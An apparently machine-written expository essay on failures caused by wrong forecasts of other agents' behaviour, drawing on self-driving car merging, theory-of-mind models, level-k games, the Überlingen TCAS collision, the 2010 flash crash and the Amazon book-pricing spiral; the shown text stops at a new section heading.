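# Failures from wrong assumptions about how other agents will behave

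## What it means for a machine to be wrong about another agent

Self-driving cars, trading programs and software assistants act among agents they do not control, and much of what they do depends on forecasts of how those agents will behave. A car joining a motorway needs a driver in the next lane to leave a gap. A trading program needs someone to buy what it sells. In each case, the system has to anticipate the behaviour of another agent, human or machine, called its counterpart. The forecast can be wrong even when the system's picture of the counterpart is exact.

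Self-driving cars make it easy to trace where such a failure begins, because their software works in stages. Cameras, radar and laser scanners supply raw measurements, from which the software estimates the position, speed and category of each nearby object. A prediction stage then forecasts the next few seconds, often as several possible paths per object, each with a probability. A planning stage compares the car's possible moves against those forecasts and picks one. Errors in one stage affect later ones, so a misprediction, meaning any wrong forecast of what another agent will do next, may originate in the measurements or the estimates of nearby objects.

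A perception error is a wrong estimate of where the other agent is, what kind of thing it is, or how fast it is moving. For example, a car's software estimates an approaching motorcycle's speed at dusk as 40 km/h when it is actually 60 km/h, and the car pulls out in front of it. A motion-model error comes from a wrong assumption about how an agent can move. For example, the software locates a lorry and its trailer correctly but predicts their path as if they were one rigid block, and the trailer cuts across the inside of the bend, where the car is waiting.

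Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and ways of reasoning to others and to predict their actions from these. Premack and Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper on chimpanzees. A theory-of-mind error is a wrong prediction caused by attributing the wrong goal, belief, degree of rationality or reaction to another agent. Suppose a driver slows down to look for a house number. The software of a self-driving car in the next lane measures the slowing exactly, but classifies it as an offer to let the car in and steers across. The driver has just seen that the house is further on and is about to speed up.

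Perception errors and prediction errors can be hard to separate in practice. Software that mistakes a police officer for an ordinary pedestrian has made a perception error, but the harm comes from its prediction that the officer will wait at the kerb. Engineers can sort many such cases with the substitution test, in which they rerun the failure with the true scene supplied.

### What a wrong probability costs

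Suppose the merging car gains G if the other driver yields. If the other driver does not yield, the cars collide and the merging car loses C. Staying in lane is worth zero. If the other driver yields with probability p, merging is worth pG − (1 − p)C on average, which is positive only when p exceeds C/(C + G). With G = 1 and C = 99, p must exceed 0.99.

Now suppose the software estimates p as 0.995 when the true value is 0.9. It calculates an average gain of 0.995 − 0.005 × 99 = 0.5 per merge, but the actual average is 0.9 − 0.1 × 99 = −9, a loss eighteen times as large as the calculated gain. The forecast "this driver will yield" is still correct nine times in ten, which might look respectable in a table of prediction scores. More accurate sensors will not help if the mistake is about the driver's intentions.

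Much smaller mistakes matter too. With these stakes, every hundredth of probability is worth one unit, so if the true p is 0.985 rather than 0.995, the expected gain of 0.5 becomes a loss of 0.5. That mistake is hard to detect from outside, because at 0.985 a run of 100 merges would still have no refusals about 22% of the time. The rule therefore depends on calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a system gives to events match how often those events occur. A single bad merge is weak evidence that the system's estimate was wrong, since drivers who truly yield 99.5% of the time will still refuse an average of once in 200 merges.

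### Ways to misread a driver

Several different mistakes about the driver can produce the same inflated p:

- The software attributes the wrong goal, as with the driver who was looking for a house number.
- It attributes the wrong belief. The driver would gladly make room but has not seen the car, which sits in the mirror's blind spot.
- It assumes too much rationality. A collision would be as bad for the other driver as for the car, yet a tired driver may misjudge the distance and fail to brake. Too little rationality is a mistake as well, though it pushes p down: the car then waits beside people who are plainly letting it in.
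- It forecasts the wrong reaction to the car's own move. The gap stays open while the car keeps its lane, and closes when the indicator comes on.
- It has a wrong idea of what the counterpart expects of the car. The driver holds speed, confident that a self-driving car will always back off.

The easiest of these errors to measure is assuming that other agents are more rational than they are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict what people had picked in 9,831 choices between gambles. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule "take the higher expected value", compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o made less rational predictions, which were closer to what the humans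 had picked.

People also tend to overestimate how rational others are when interpreting their behavior. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between GPT-4o's inferences and people's in a second task, which was to infer someone's preferences from their choices. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to catch such errors by having a person review the forecasts, because a forecast that assumes too much rationality is likely to look right to the reviewer.

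### Working backwards from actions to goals

A woman walking down the street pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat this everyday puzzle as planning in reverse. Planning goes from goals and beliefs to actions; an observer goes from actions back to the goals and beliefs that would explain them. What makes the reversal possible is a principle of rationality, the expectation that agents pursue their goals efficiently, given what they believe. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) puts the method, known as Bayesian theory of mind, in one line:

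P(M | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | M, environment) × P(M | environment)

Here M is a candidate mental state. The second-to-last factor is how likely the observed actions would be if M were true, and the last is how plausible M was beforehand.

The example of the slowing driver, with invented figures, shows how a theory-of-mind error enters this formula. Yielding and not yielding start out equally likely. In the software's model, a driver who means to yield slows down in any given second four times as often as one who does not. If each second counts as independent evidence, four seconds of slowing bring the odds of yielding to 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 to 1, so p is 0.996 and the car merges. But even with every speed measurement correct, the model may be wrong about drivers who do not mean to yield. If they slow twice as often as it assumes, each second only doubles the odds, which reach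 16 to 1 after four seconds. Then p is 0.94, and the car should have stayed where it was.

A machine can also be wrong about what another agent believes. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which people watched an animated student leave his office for lunch. He passes a Korean food truck, walks round a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck was behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. The paper's model reaches the same conclusion by splitting the likelihood into three parts: what the student can see from where he stands, how that changes his beliefs, and what he would do given his beliefs and desires. A reduced version of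 the model assumes that the agent always knows the true state of the world, so it cannot represent a false belief. A traffic predictor that made the same assumption could not represent a driver who has not checked the mirror.

Both models of Baker and co-workers treat human imperfection as noise, in which the agent usually takes the best action and now and then a worse one. Real mistakes have more structure. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) gave the imagined agent three separate ways to go wrong. It can briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, or fumble an action. In one puzzle, the agent uses up a key on the first door and can then no longer reach the red gem it wants. Human observers and the new model both identified the red gem as the goal as soon as that door opened. The older noise-only model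 shifted its estimate towards the yellow gem, because a competent planner heading for red would not have wasted the key. In a second task, with lettered blocks, the noise-only model interpreted "paer" as a step towards "reap", whereas people saw a misspelt "pear".

Across all the examples, the new model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 in the gem puzzle and 0.86 in the block task, although simpler models did slightly better where the only mistakes were fumbled actions. These correlations measure agreement with human observers, and Liu and colleagues' findings about such observers imply that a model can agree with them and still be wrong about the person observed.

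All of this requires someone to first choose the right mental variables. *AutoToM* (2025) automates that choice with a system that proposes a model of the agent and adjusts it as it goes.

### How many steps ahead the other thinks

Unlike the student at the food trucks, who is dealing with a building, a driver in traffic is dealing with other people who are also making guesses. Predicting what they will do requires some idea of how far their reasoning goes. Economists study this with a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

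A level-0 player picks at random, which averages 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else does this and picks 33, and a level-2 player expects 33s and picks 22. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) writes this level-k reasoning as s_k = γ^k × s_0, where s_0 is the starting guess of 50 and γ is two-thirds. The sequence shrinks towards zero, the game's equilibrium, which is what every player would choose if all of them reasoned without limit and knew that the others did too. Players' levels can be identified from how they explain their choices. In an example from *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), a level-1 player expects the others to choose 50 to 55 and proposes 35, without considering that they might be making the same calculation.

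*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) assumes instead that a k-step player expects a mixture of all the lower levels, in the right relative proportions, and not only the level just below. An average of 1.5 steps fits data from many games. At that value, in the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to guess randomly and 60% to take one step. The player therefore expects an average of 40 and guesses about 27. Real groups average between 20 and 35. Players in this model reason correctly from their beliefs, but they wrongly assume that everyone else takes fewer steps of reasoning than they do.

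A system can also overestimate how deeply others reason, and reasoning more deeply itself doesn't prevent this error. A player who works out that the answer is zero, and plays it, loses to an ordinary group. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) had five language models from 2024 and 2025 play against a described group of undergraduates, replicating a classic experiment in which the students' average was 36.73. The models' averages ranged from 2.80 for Llama-4-Maverick to 22.24 for GPT-4o mini, and the paper concludes that language models tend to see competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. The winning number was two-thirds of the students' average, or about 24.5. GPT-4o mini overestimated the students only slightly, so it came close to the winning number, closer than the students' own average, while Llama-4-Maverick missed it by more than 20.

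### Predictors that learn from watching

The methods described so far start from a hand-written account of how agents decide. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet to learn its own. One part of the network summarizes an agent's character from its past episodes, a second summarizes the current episode, and a third combines the two summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

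The researchers tested ToMnet on a version of the Sally-Anne test, which checks whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief (later researchers gave such tests to language models). Agents moved around a small grid looking for a favourite object, and sometimes the objects swapped places out of the agent's sight. Although ToMnet received the whole grid as input, it predicted that an agent who had missed the swap would go to the object's old location, even when its training data contained no swaps. However, it distinguished only imprecisely between what an agent could and could not see, and overestimated how much distant changes would affect the agent's behaviour.

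A learned predictor's expectations also depend on the agents in its training data. In the simplest of the experiments, some agents had near-fixed habits and others moved erratically, and a ToMnet trained on one kind predicted new agents of that kind better than agents of the other. Training on both kinds solved the problem in the grid. A traffic predictor trained on one city's drivers faces the same problem in the next city, and there are far more kinds of driver than there were kinds of agent in the grid. ToMnet also only observed agents, and none of them could respond to it.

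### Why a counterpart is not a falling rock

Unlike a falling rock, whose path doesn't depend on anyone's forecast, a driver reacts to what a self-driving car does. The probability p that the driver yields changes if the car starts to edge across instead of waiting, so p depends on both the driver and the car's own move. Recordings of past traffic contain only reactions to moves that somebody actually made.

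When a self-driving car predicts what a human driver will do, the driver may also be predicting the car. Suppose the two meet at a narrow bridge. They collide if each predicts that the other will wait, and neither moves if each predicts that the other will go. People bring particular expectations to machines, as *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports in its title. A program that learned about people only from games among people would have no data on those expectations.

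Other agents also learn. When the same group repeats the guessing game, Camerer and colleagues note, the average moves close to zero, so a forecast that was right in the first round soon becomes wrong. A system has to update its forecasts at the same pace, and some do not. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had small Qwen 2.5 models play ten rounds of a game in which players pay into a shared pot. People start by paying in about half their money and give less over time. The models' payments stayed flat or rose at every model size, which Teo attributes to the models not updating their beliefs about the other players between rounds.

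Other agents can learn how a machine behaves and exploit it. If drivers on a commuter route discover that self-driving cars always brake for anyone who holds speed, more of them will hold speed. The rate at which drivers yield can then drift from the 0.995 that engineers measured down to 0.9, resulting in an average loss of 9 per merge, even though the cars' sensors and software haven't changed.

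## Aircraft collision warnings and pilots who did not follow them, from 2002

Airliners carried software that depends on forecasts of human behaviour long before cars did. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, instructs them to climb or descend. The pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves. TCAS is a last line of defence when air traffic controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. The United States made it compulsory on airliners with more than 30 seats at the end of 1993, and Europe began to require it in 2000.

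### How TCAS chooses an instruction

Germany's air accident investigators describe the system in detail in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), as do Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. It works in five steps:

1. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The replies contain their altitude, and the timing and direction of each reply give distance and bearing.
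2. It extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will then be.
3. If they are on course to pass too close, it issues a warning ("traffic, traffic") and then an instruction, called a resolution advisory. Above 20,000 feet, the warning comes about 48 seconds before closest approach and the instruction about 35 seconds before.
4. To choose the instruction, it simulates a climb and a descent. In each, the pilot waits 5 seconds and then changes vertical speed with an acceleration of a quarter of g. TCAS picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the gentlest rate that gives enough.
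5. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". If both units pick the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher identification number has to switch.

The usual first instruction is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who responds exactly as in the simulation moves about 700 feet in 35 seconds, so two crews who both comply end up about 1,400 feet further apart. If one crew goes the wrong way, both aircraft climb or descend together, and the manoeuvres add no separation.

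The calculation in step 4 uses a single pilot response with no probability attached, so TCAS in effect treats prompt compliance as certain. It can later strengthen, weaken or reverse an instruction, and its designers added many rules to allow for variation among pilots, but the plan still depends on compliance. According to US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a delayed or reluctant response could cancel the protection.

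### The near miss of January 2001

On 31 January 2001, a Japanese controller noticed that two Japan Airlines jets were converging near Yaizu. According to the Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, he mistakenly ordered the Boeing 747 to descend instead of the other jet, a DC-10. Immediately afterwards, the collision warning system, TCAS, issued "climb" to the 747 and "descend" to the DC-10. The 747's captain followed the controller and the DC-10's captain followed TCAS, so both jets descended. They narrowly missed each other, and 100 people aboard the 747 were injured, according to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001).

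Within months, FlightGlobal (2001) reported that the 747 crew had ignored an instruction to climb while the other pilot obeyed an instruction to descend. Japanese investigators recommended that international rules give TCAS priority over controllers, but by the time Fullbrook (2002) reported this, the same sequence of events had caused a collision over southern Germany.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

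A Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet at night, on paths that crossed at right angles near the town of Überlingen. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert on the controller's screen, and he was busy with a late Airbus on another frequency.

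BFU reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders, radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer:

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts to give an instruction to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | The crew begins to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
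| 34 | | The pilot switches off the autopilot and descends |
| 33 | The copilot points out the climb instruction; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; the copilot points this out too | |
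| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die | |

BFU found that the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed TCAS. It also found that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also directed the Boeing to descend.

The people involved also made wrong predictions. The controller expected the Boeing to stay level, so he thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. He had no automatic way of seeing TCAS instructions, and his radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. The BFU suggests that the instructor in command of the Tupolev may not have known that TCAS normally sends the other aircraft the opposite way. If so, he too had no reason to expect the Boeing to descend.

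The controller made the one error about position, telling the Tupolev crew that the Boeing was ahead to the right when it was ahead to the left. The TCAS position data was correct. Investigators found no sign of a malfunction in either unit, and the Tupolev's computer had recorded the Boeing's approach and descent almost until impact.

### Why the advice did not reverse

Both aircraft carried version 7 of TCAS, which could reverse an instruction during an encounter. A reversal would have told the Boeing to climb while the Tupolev continued down. BFU lists the conditions:

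- At least 9 seconds have passed since the first instruction.
- At least 4 seconds remain before the predicted collision.
- The predicted separation is larger in the new direction than in the old one, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

The two timing conditions held for more than 20 seconds, but the aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, and 8 seconds before the collision their altitudes still differed by less than 100 feet. The designers had included these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which might have led pilots to distrust the system. As a result, the system could detect that a crew had disobeyed only once one aircraft was clearly above or below the other, which may never happen when both descend together.

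EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, simulated the encounter and confirmed that the alerts had followed the design. It then tested a modification that engineers had developed before the accident. With the new logic, TCAS reversed its instructions, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed them. The collision had happened even though the data were correct, and changing only the logic was enough to provide a way to avoid it.

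The mistake counts as a theory-of-mind error because TCAS predicted the wrong reaction from the Tupolev's crew, though it is a very simple one because the software had no representation of what the crew believed. The crew had just heard a controller describe the conflict and give an order to resolve it. The BFU assumes that they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. TCAS did not receive the controller's instructions, so it could not have used them to predict that the crew would refuse, but it could have responded sooner to the descent it was measuring.

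### Version 7.1

The first repair changed the rules of TCAS but kept its design. According to the FAA's booklet on version 7.1, the update improves reversals in "vertical chase situations", where both aircraft climb or descend together. It also replaces the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off".

The new wording addressed another wrong assumption about pilots. The old instruction always meant that pilots should reduce their rate of climb or descent, but monitoring in Europe found many cases in which they increased it, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*. The engineers did not change the forecast but made the instruction harder to misunderstand, so that pilots would be more likely to behave as the software expected.

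Standards bodies approved version 7.1 in 2008. FAA slides give December 2015 as the European deadline for all aircraft that must carry TCAS, and January 2017, more than 14 years after the collision, as the international deadline for refitting older ones.

### ACAS X: planning for pilots who respond late

Repairing TCAS one case at a time is slow, partly because its logic is a large collection of interacting rules. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes that logic as difficult to modify. ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS, replaces the rules with a table, computed in advance, of the best action in each situation.

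The calculation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. A state describes the positions and speeds of the aircraft, and there may be as many as 10 million of them. The actions are the possible instructions, including none. A near collision has a very high cost, while issuing an instruction, strengthening it or reversing it has a small one. The expected cost J of being in state s is:

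J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

Here c is the immediate cost of action a, and P is the probability that it leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where the collision states are known, and works backwards one step at a time. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the computation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system updates its estimate of the situation every second and looks up the best action in the table.

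P contains the assumptions about pilots. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pilot must start to climb at least 10 seconds before closest approach. If every pilot takes exactly 5 seconds to respond, an instruction works equally well with 20 seconds left or with 15, so the system might as well wait. Now suppose instead that a pilot who has not yet responded has a one-in-five chance of responding each second. The average delay is still 5 seconds, but waiting until 15 seconds are left, rather than giving the instruction at 20, raises the chance of responding too late from 11% to 33%.

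The real ACAS X model likewise assigns some probability to a wide range of delays in the pilot's response, and a delay longer than the encounter amounts to no response. ACAS X weights each possible response by its likelihood, whereas engineers have proposed fixed limits on what a self-driving car may assume about other road users.

Mid-air collisions are too rare for accident counts to show whether ACAS X is safer than TCAS. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate for jet airliners at about one per 100 million flight hours. Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore compared the two systems in simulated encounters. ACAS X reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by 47% relative to TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts overall. Alerts fell most in encounters where aircraft routinely pass at a safe distance, by 56% when they were 500 feet apart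 vertically and by 78% at 1,000 feet.

On approaches to parallel runways, though, ACAS X issued 38% more alerts than TCAS. The model behind the table did not include these approaches, in which pilots fly near each other on purpose. The system also had no information about what the pilots or controllers intended, and including a wider range of reaction times in the model does not correct a wrong guess about a pilot's goal.

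The simulations also depend on assumptions about pilots. Some of the older stress tests used flight paths recorded before TCAS existed, so testers had to use a model to add the pilots' responses to its instructions. If every pilot in that model obeys, the tests cannot reveal problems that arise when pilots disobey.

ACAS X has since become a family of systems. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, lists Xa for airliners, Xu and sXu for large and small drones, and Xr for helicopters. In 2024 the FAA still listed TCAS requirements for airliners, and it is unclear how many airliners had switched to ACAS Xa by the end of 2026.

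### Was it a failure of training?

In its report, the German agency BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against TCAS as the immediate causes of the collision. It identified inadequate staffing in Zurich and incomplete, partly contradictory rules about TCAS as underlying causes. It did not list the reversal logic as a cause. Skyguide, the Swiss company that employed the controller, accepted that it had not run its training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

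The contrast between the two crews supports this view. The Boeing's pilots had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator, and their aircraft began to descend about two seconds after the instruction. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course but had no simulator practice. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction but also described following the controller as the most important means of avoiding a collision. In October 2002, BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says. The ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) drew the same lesson from the Japanese case.

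On this reading, the remedy is to enforce compliance rather than change the assumption that pilots will comply. BFU takes this view, arguing that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere rely on it. Clearer rules and better training probably do make the assumption more accurate. But two crews from different countries went against TCAS within 18 months, and Kochenderfer and colleagues note that radar recordings show pilots departing from the response TCAS was designed for. A system designed to allow for some disobedience can still prevent a collision when training fails, but only if at least one crew complies. Even with the modified logic, the people over Überlingen would have survived only if the Boeing's crew had obeyed a sudden order to climb.

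## Trading and pricing programs that misread other traders, from 2010

Pilots and the designers of TCAS both want to avoid collisions, so training can bring pilots' behaviour closer to what the designers assumed. Traders have no reason to behave as the designers of someone else's program assumed, and they often profit from its mistakes. Many traders are also programs, whose rules outsiders never see.

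Like TCAS, most trading and pricing programs have no representation of what others want or believe. They follow a rule for when to buy or sell and at what price, and the rule works only if other traders behave in a certain way.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. In a joint report later that year, the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the fall to one large sale. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account at length. A mutual fund group wanted to protect its shareholdings against a market fall, so it set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

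Selling that many contracts at once would have pushed the price down, so the fund used a program to spread out the sale. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. That rule is sensible on an ordinary day, because heavy trading usually means that many people want to buy, and a seller who accounts for only 9% of it should hardly disturb the price. But volume also includes trades by people who don't intend to keep what they buy.

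Many of the buyers that afternoon were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold large positions for long. They bought contracts from the fund's program and soon resold them, often to one another and many times over. Each resale added to the trading volume, and the fund's program sold faster when volume rose.

The strength of this feedback depends on how many times a contract changes hands before it reaches someone who keeps it. Call that number m, and let V be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the program. If the program sells S contracts a minute, total volume is V + mS, and its sales settle where

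S = 0.09 × (V + mS), which gives S = 0.09V / (1 − 0.09m)

Suppose V is 20,000, an invented figure, and the number of people who want to own the contracts stays the same throughout. If every contract goes straight to a buyer who keeps it, m is 1 and the program sells about 1,980 contracts a minute. At m = 6 it sells about 3,900 a minute, and at m = 10 it sells 18,000. At m = 12 or more, sales keep growing until something else stops them.

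The real program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., or some 2,700 a minute. In the last five minutes, the price of the E-mini fell by more than 5%. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds, during which traders could still submit, change or cancel orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its earlier price.

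Meanwhile, other traders had spread the selling to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. Investors who place these orders count on finding buyers near that level, but for several minutes there were no such buyers.

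The fund's program had the right figure for volume, but its rule treated a buyer who would resell within seconds like one who meant to keep the contract. This amounts to attributing the wrong goal to the buyer rather than misperceiving the market. Like TCAS, the program attributed goals only through the rule its designers had written.

### The dispute over the cause

Economists disagree about how much of the crash the fund's program explains. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, by account, for 6 May and the three days before it. They identified accounts that had both bought and sold on those earlier days without building up large positions, and divided these intermediaries into High Frequency Traders and less active Market Makers. The two groups' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts during the four days, so other buyers had to take most of what the fund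 was selling. The theory they tested predicts that such buyers appear only after a large drop in price.

The same records are evidence against the idea that fast traders panicked. The second-by-second relation between their holdings and the price was the same during the crash as before it, while the slower Market Makers' relation changed. But the fast traders' usual pattern includes selling in the same second as the price falls, so they could make the fall worse without changing their behavior. Because that behavior was consistent, a seller who had studied them from Monday to Wednesday could have predicted on Thursday that they would not hold the contracts for long.

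Kirilenko and colleagues summarize several accounts that give other causes for the crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found abnormal levels of "order-flow toxicity" in the hours before it, a sign that intermediaries risked trading against better-informed traders. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between the prices of the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. The data company Nanex argues that the program never submitted an order that would trade at once against existing bids. If so, its sell orders stayed in the market until buyers accepted them, and it is harder to see how they drove the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, report that half its orders were market orders, which trade at once.

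In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. This practice, called spoofing, works by making other traders and their programs expect selling that never comes. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed. If the fund's program was only one of several causes, it was responsible for less of the damage, but its rule was just as wrong about buyers.

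### Two day traders and a broker's program in Norway

Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, profited from the way one particular program reacted to trades, whereas Sarao's fake orders would have worked on any trader who took them seriously. The program belonged to Timber Hill, a unit of the US firm Interactive Brokers, and traded shares on the Oslo exchange. The two men independently worked out how it reacted to certain patterns of trades. Information Age reports that Larsen told a newspaper he had never aimed to trick the program and that a handful of trades was enough to reveal how it behaved.

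It makes sense for a program that quotes share prices to raise them after somebody buys, because the buyer may know something about the company. If the program kept selling at the old price, it would lose money to every well-informed trader. It therefore treats an order as evidence of what the trader believes the share is worth. But if a small order moves the price as much as a large one, a trader can cheaply push the price up with small orders that don't reflect what they believe.

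In an invented example, a program offers to buy a share at 100.00 kroner and sell it at 100.10, and raises both prices by 0.10 after every purchase of any size. A trader buys 2,000 shares at 100.10. He then makes ten purchases of one share each, for about 1,000 kroner in all. After these eleven purchases the program is offering to buy at 101.10, so he sells everything back to it and gains about 2,000 kroner. The program records every trade correctly but wrongly treats the ten small purchases as signs that the share is worth more.

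According to Financial Planning's *Norwegian Day Traders Arrested for Cracking Brokerage Algorithm*, police counted more than 2,200 orders in the shares of three companies, Hafslund, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell, up to March 2008. Veiby made 250,000 kroner and Larsen 160,000, together about $67,000 at the time. That averages less than 190 kroner per order, which would be easy to overlook in a single trade.

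Prosecutors argued that the two had given "false and misleading signals about supply, demand and prices". A court convicted them of market manipulation in 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences and fines. They won on appeal by arguing that working out how a program will react is not manipulation. The prosecutors then appealed to Norway's Supreme Court, which acquitted both men in 2012, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*. The court did so partly because they had traded openly, according to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian day traders cleared of wrongdoing*. Larsen had said that "any rational investor" could have done the same.

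The ruling left Timber Hill with the losses caused by its program's predictability. The company would probably not have found this weakness by testing the program on old market data, because Larsen and Veiby were responding to the program itself when they placed their orders.

### A book about flies for $23.7 million

In April 2011 a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's lab wanted to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54. It also listed two new ones, at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011). Eisen checked the next day and found that both prices had gone up, though neither seller was trying to exploit the other.

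He kept watching and worked out the two sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one, as Druett (2011) quotes from his account. One full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

so that both prices rose by nearly 27% a day. Starting from the prices that Eisen's laboratory first saw, the two rules give these figures:

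| Rounds completed | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
| 1 | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| 5 | $5.68 million | $7.22 million |
| 10 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

The peak was $23,698,655.93, on 18 April, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). The number of rounds n that it takes to get from one price to another is the logarithm of their ratio divided by the logarithm of 1.2684:

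n = ln(23,698,655.93 / 2,198,177.95) / ln(1.2684) = 10.0

January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) has Eisen watching the prices from 8 to 18 April, which fits ten rounds at one a day. By the same formula, if bordeebook's copy had started at $35.54, the price of the cheapest used copy, it would have taken 57 rounds to pass its eventual peak, so the spiral would have begun in roughly late February. A starting price of $100 shortens this by only four or five days. Apparently nobody at either firm looked at the listing for about seven weeks.

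Each rule makes sense on its own. By staying just below its rival, profnath would appear as the cheapest seller of a new copy. Eisen suggested that bordeebook charged more because it did not have the book and would have to buy profnath's copy to fill an order. Both rules would have worked against a seller with a fixed price based on the book's value, but neither allowed for a rival that changed its price in response to theirs.

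Both programs read the other's price correctly to the cent, so more accurate data would not have changed the outcome. Prices rise without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and fall towards zero if it is below 1, as they would if each seller slightly undercut the other. A seller who knew only its own multiplier could not tell which would happen, but a price cap in either program would have stopped the rise.

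The spiral stopped when profnath noticed and lowered its price, and bordeebook's price fell too. The sellers lost at most one book sale, but this is the clearest of these cases because it involved no deception and two multiplications reproduce the whole failure.

### Bots on Ethereum that trusted validators

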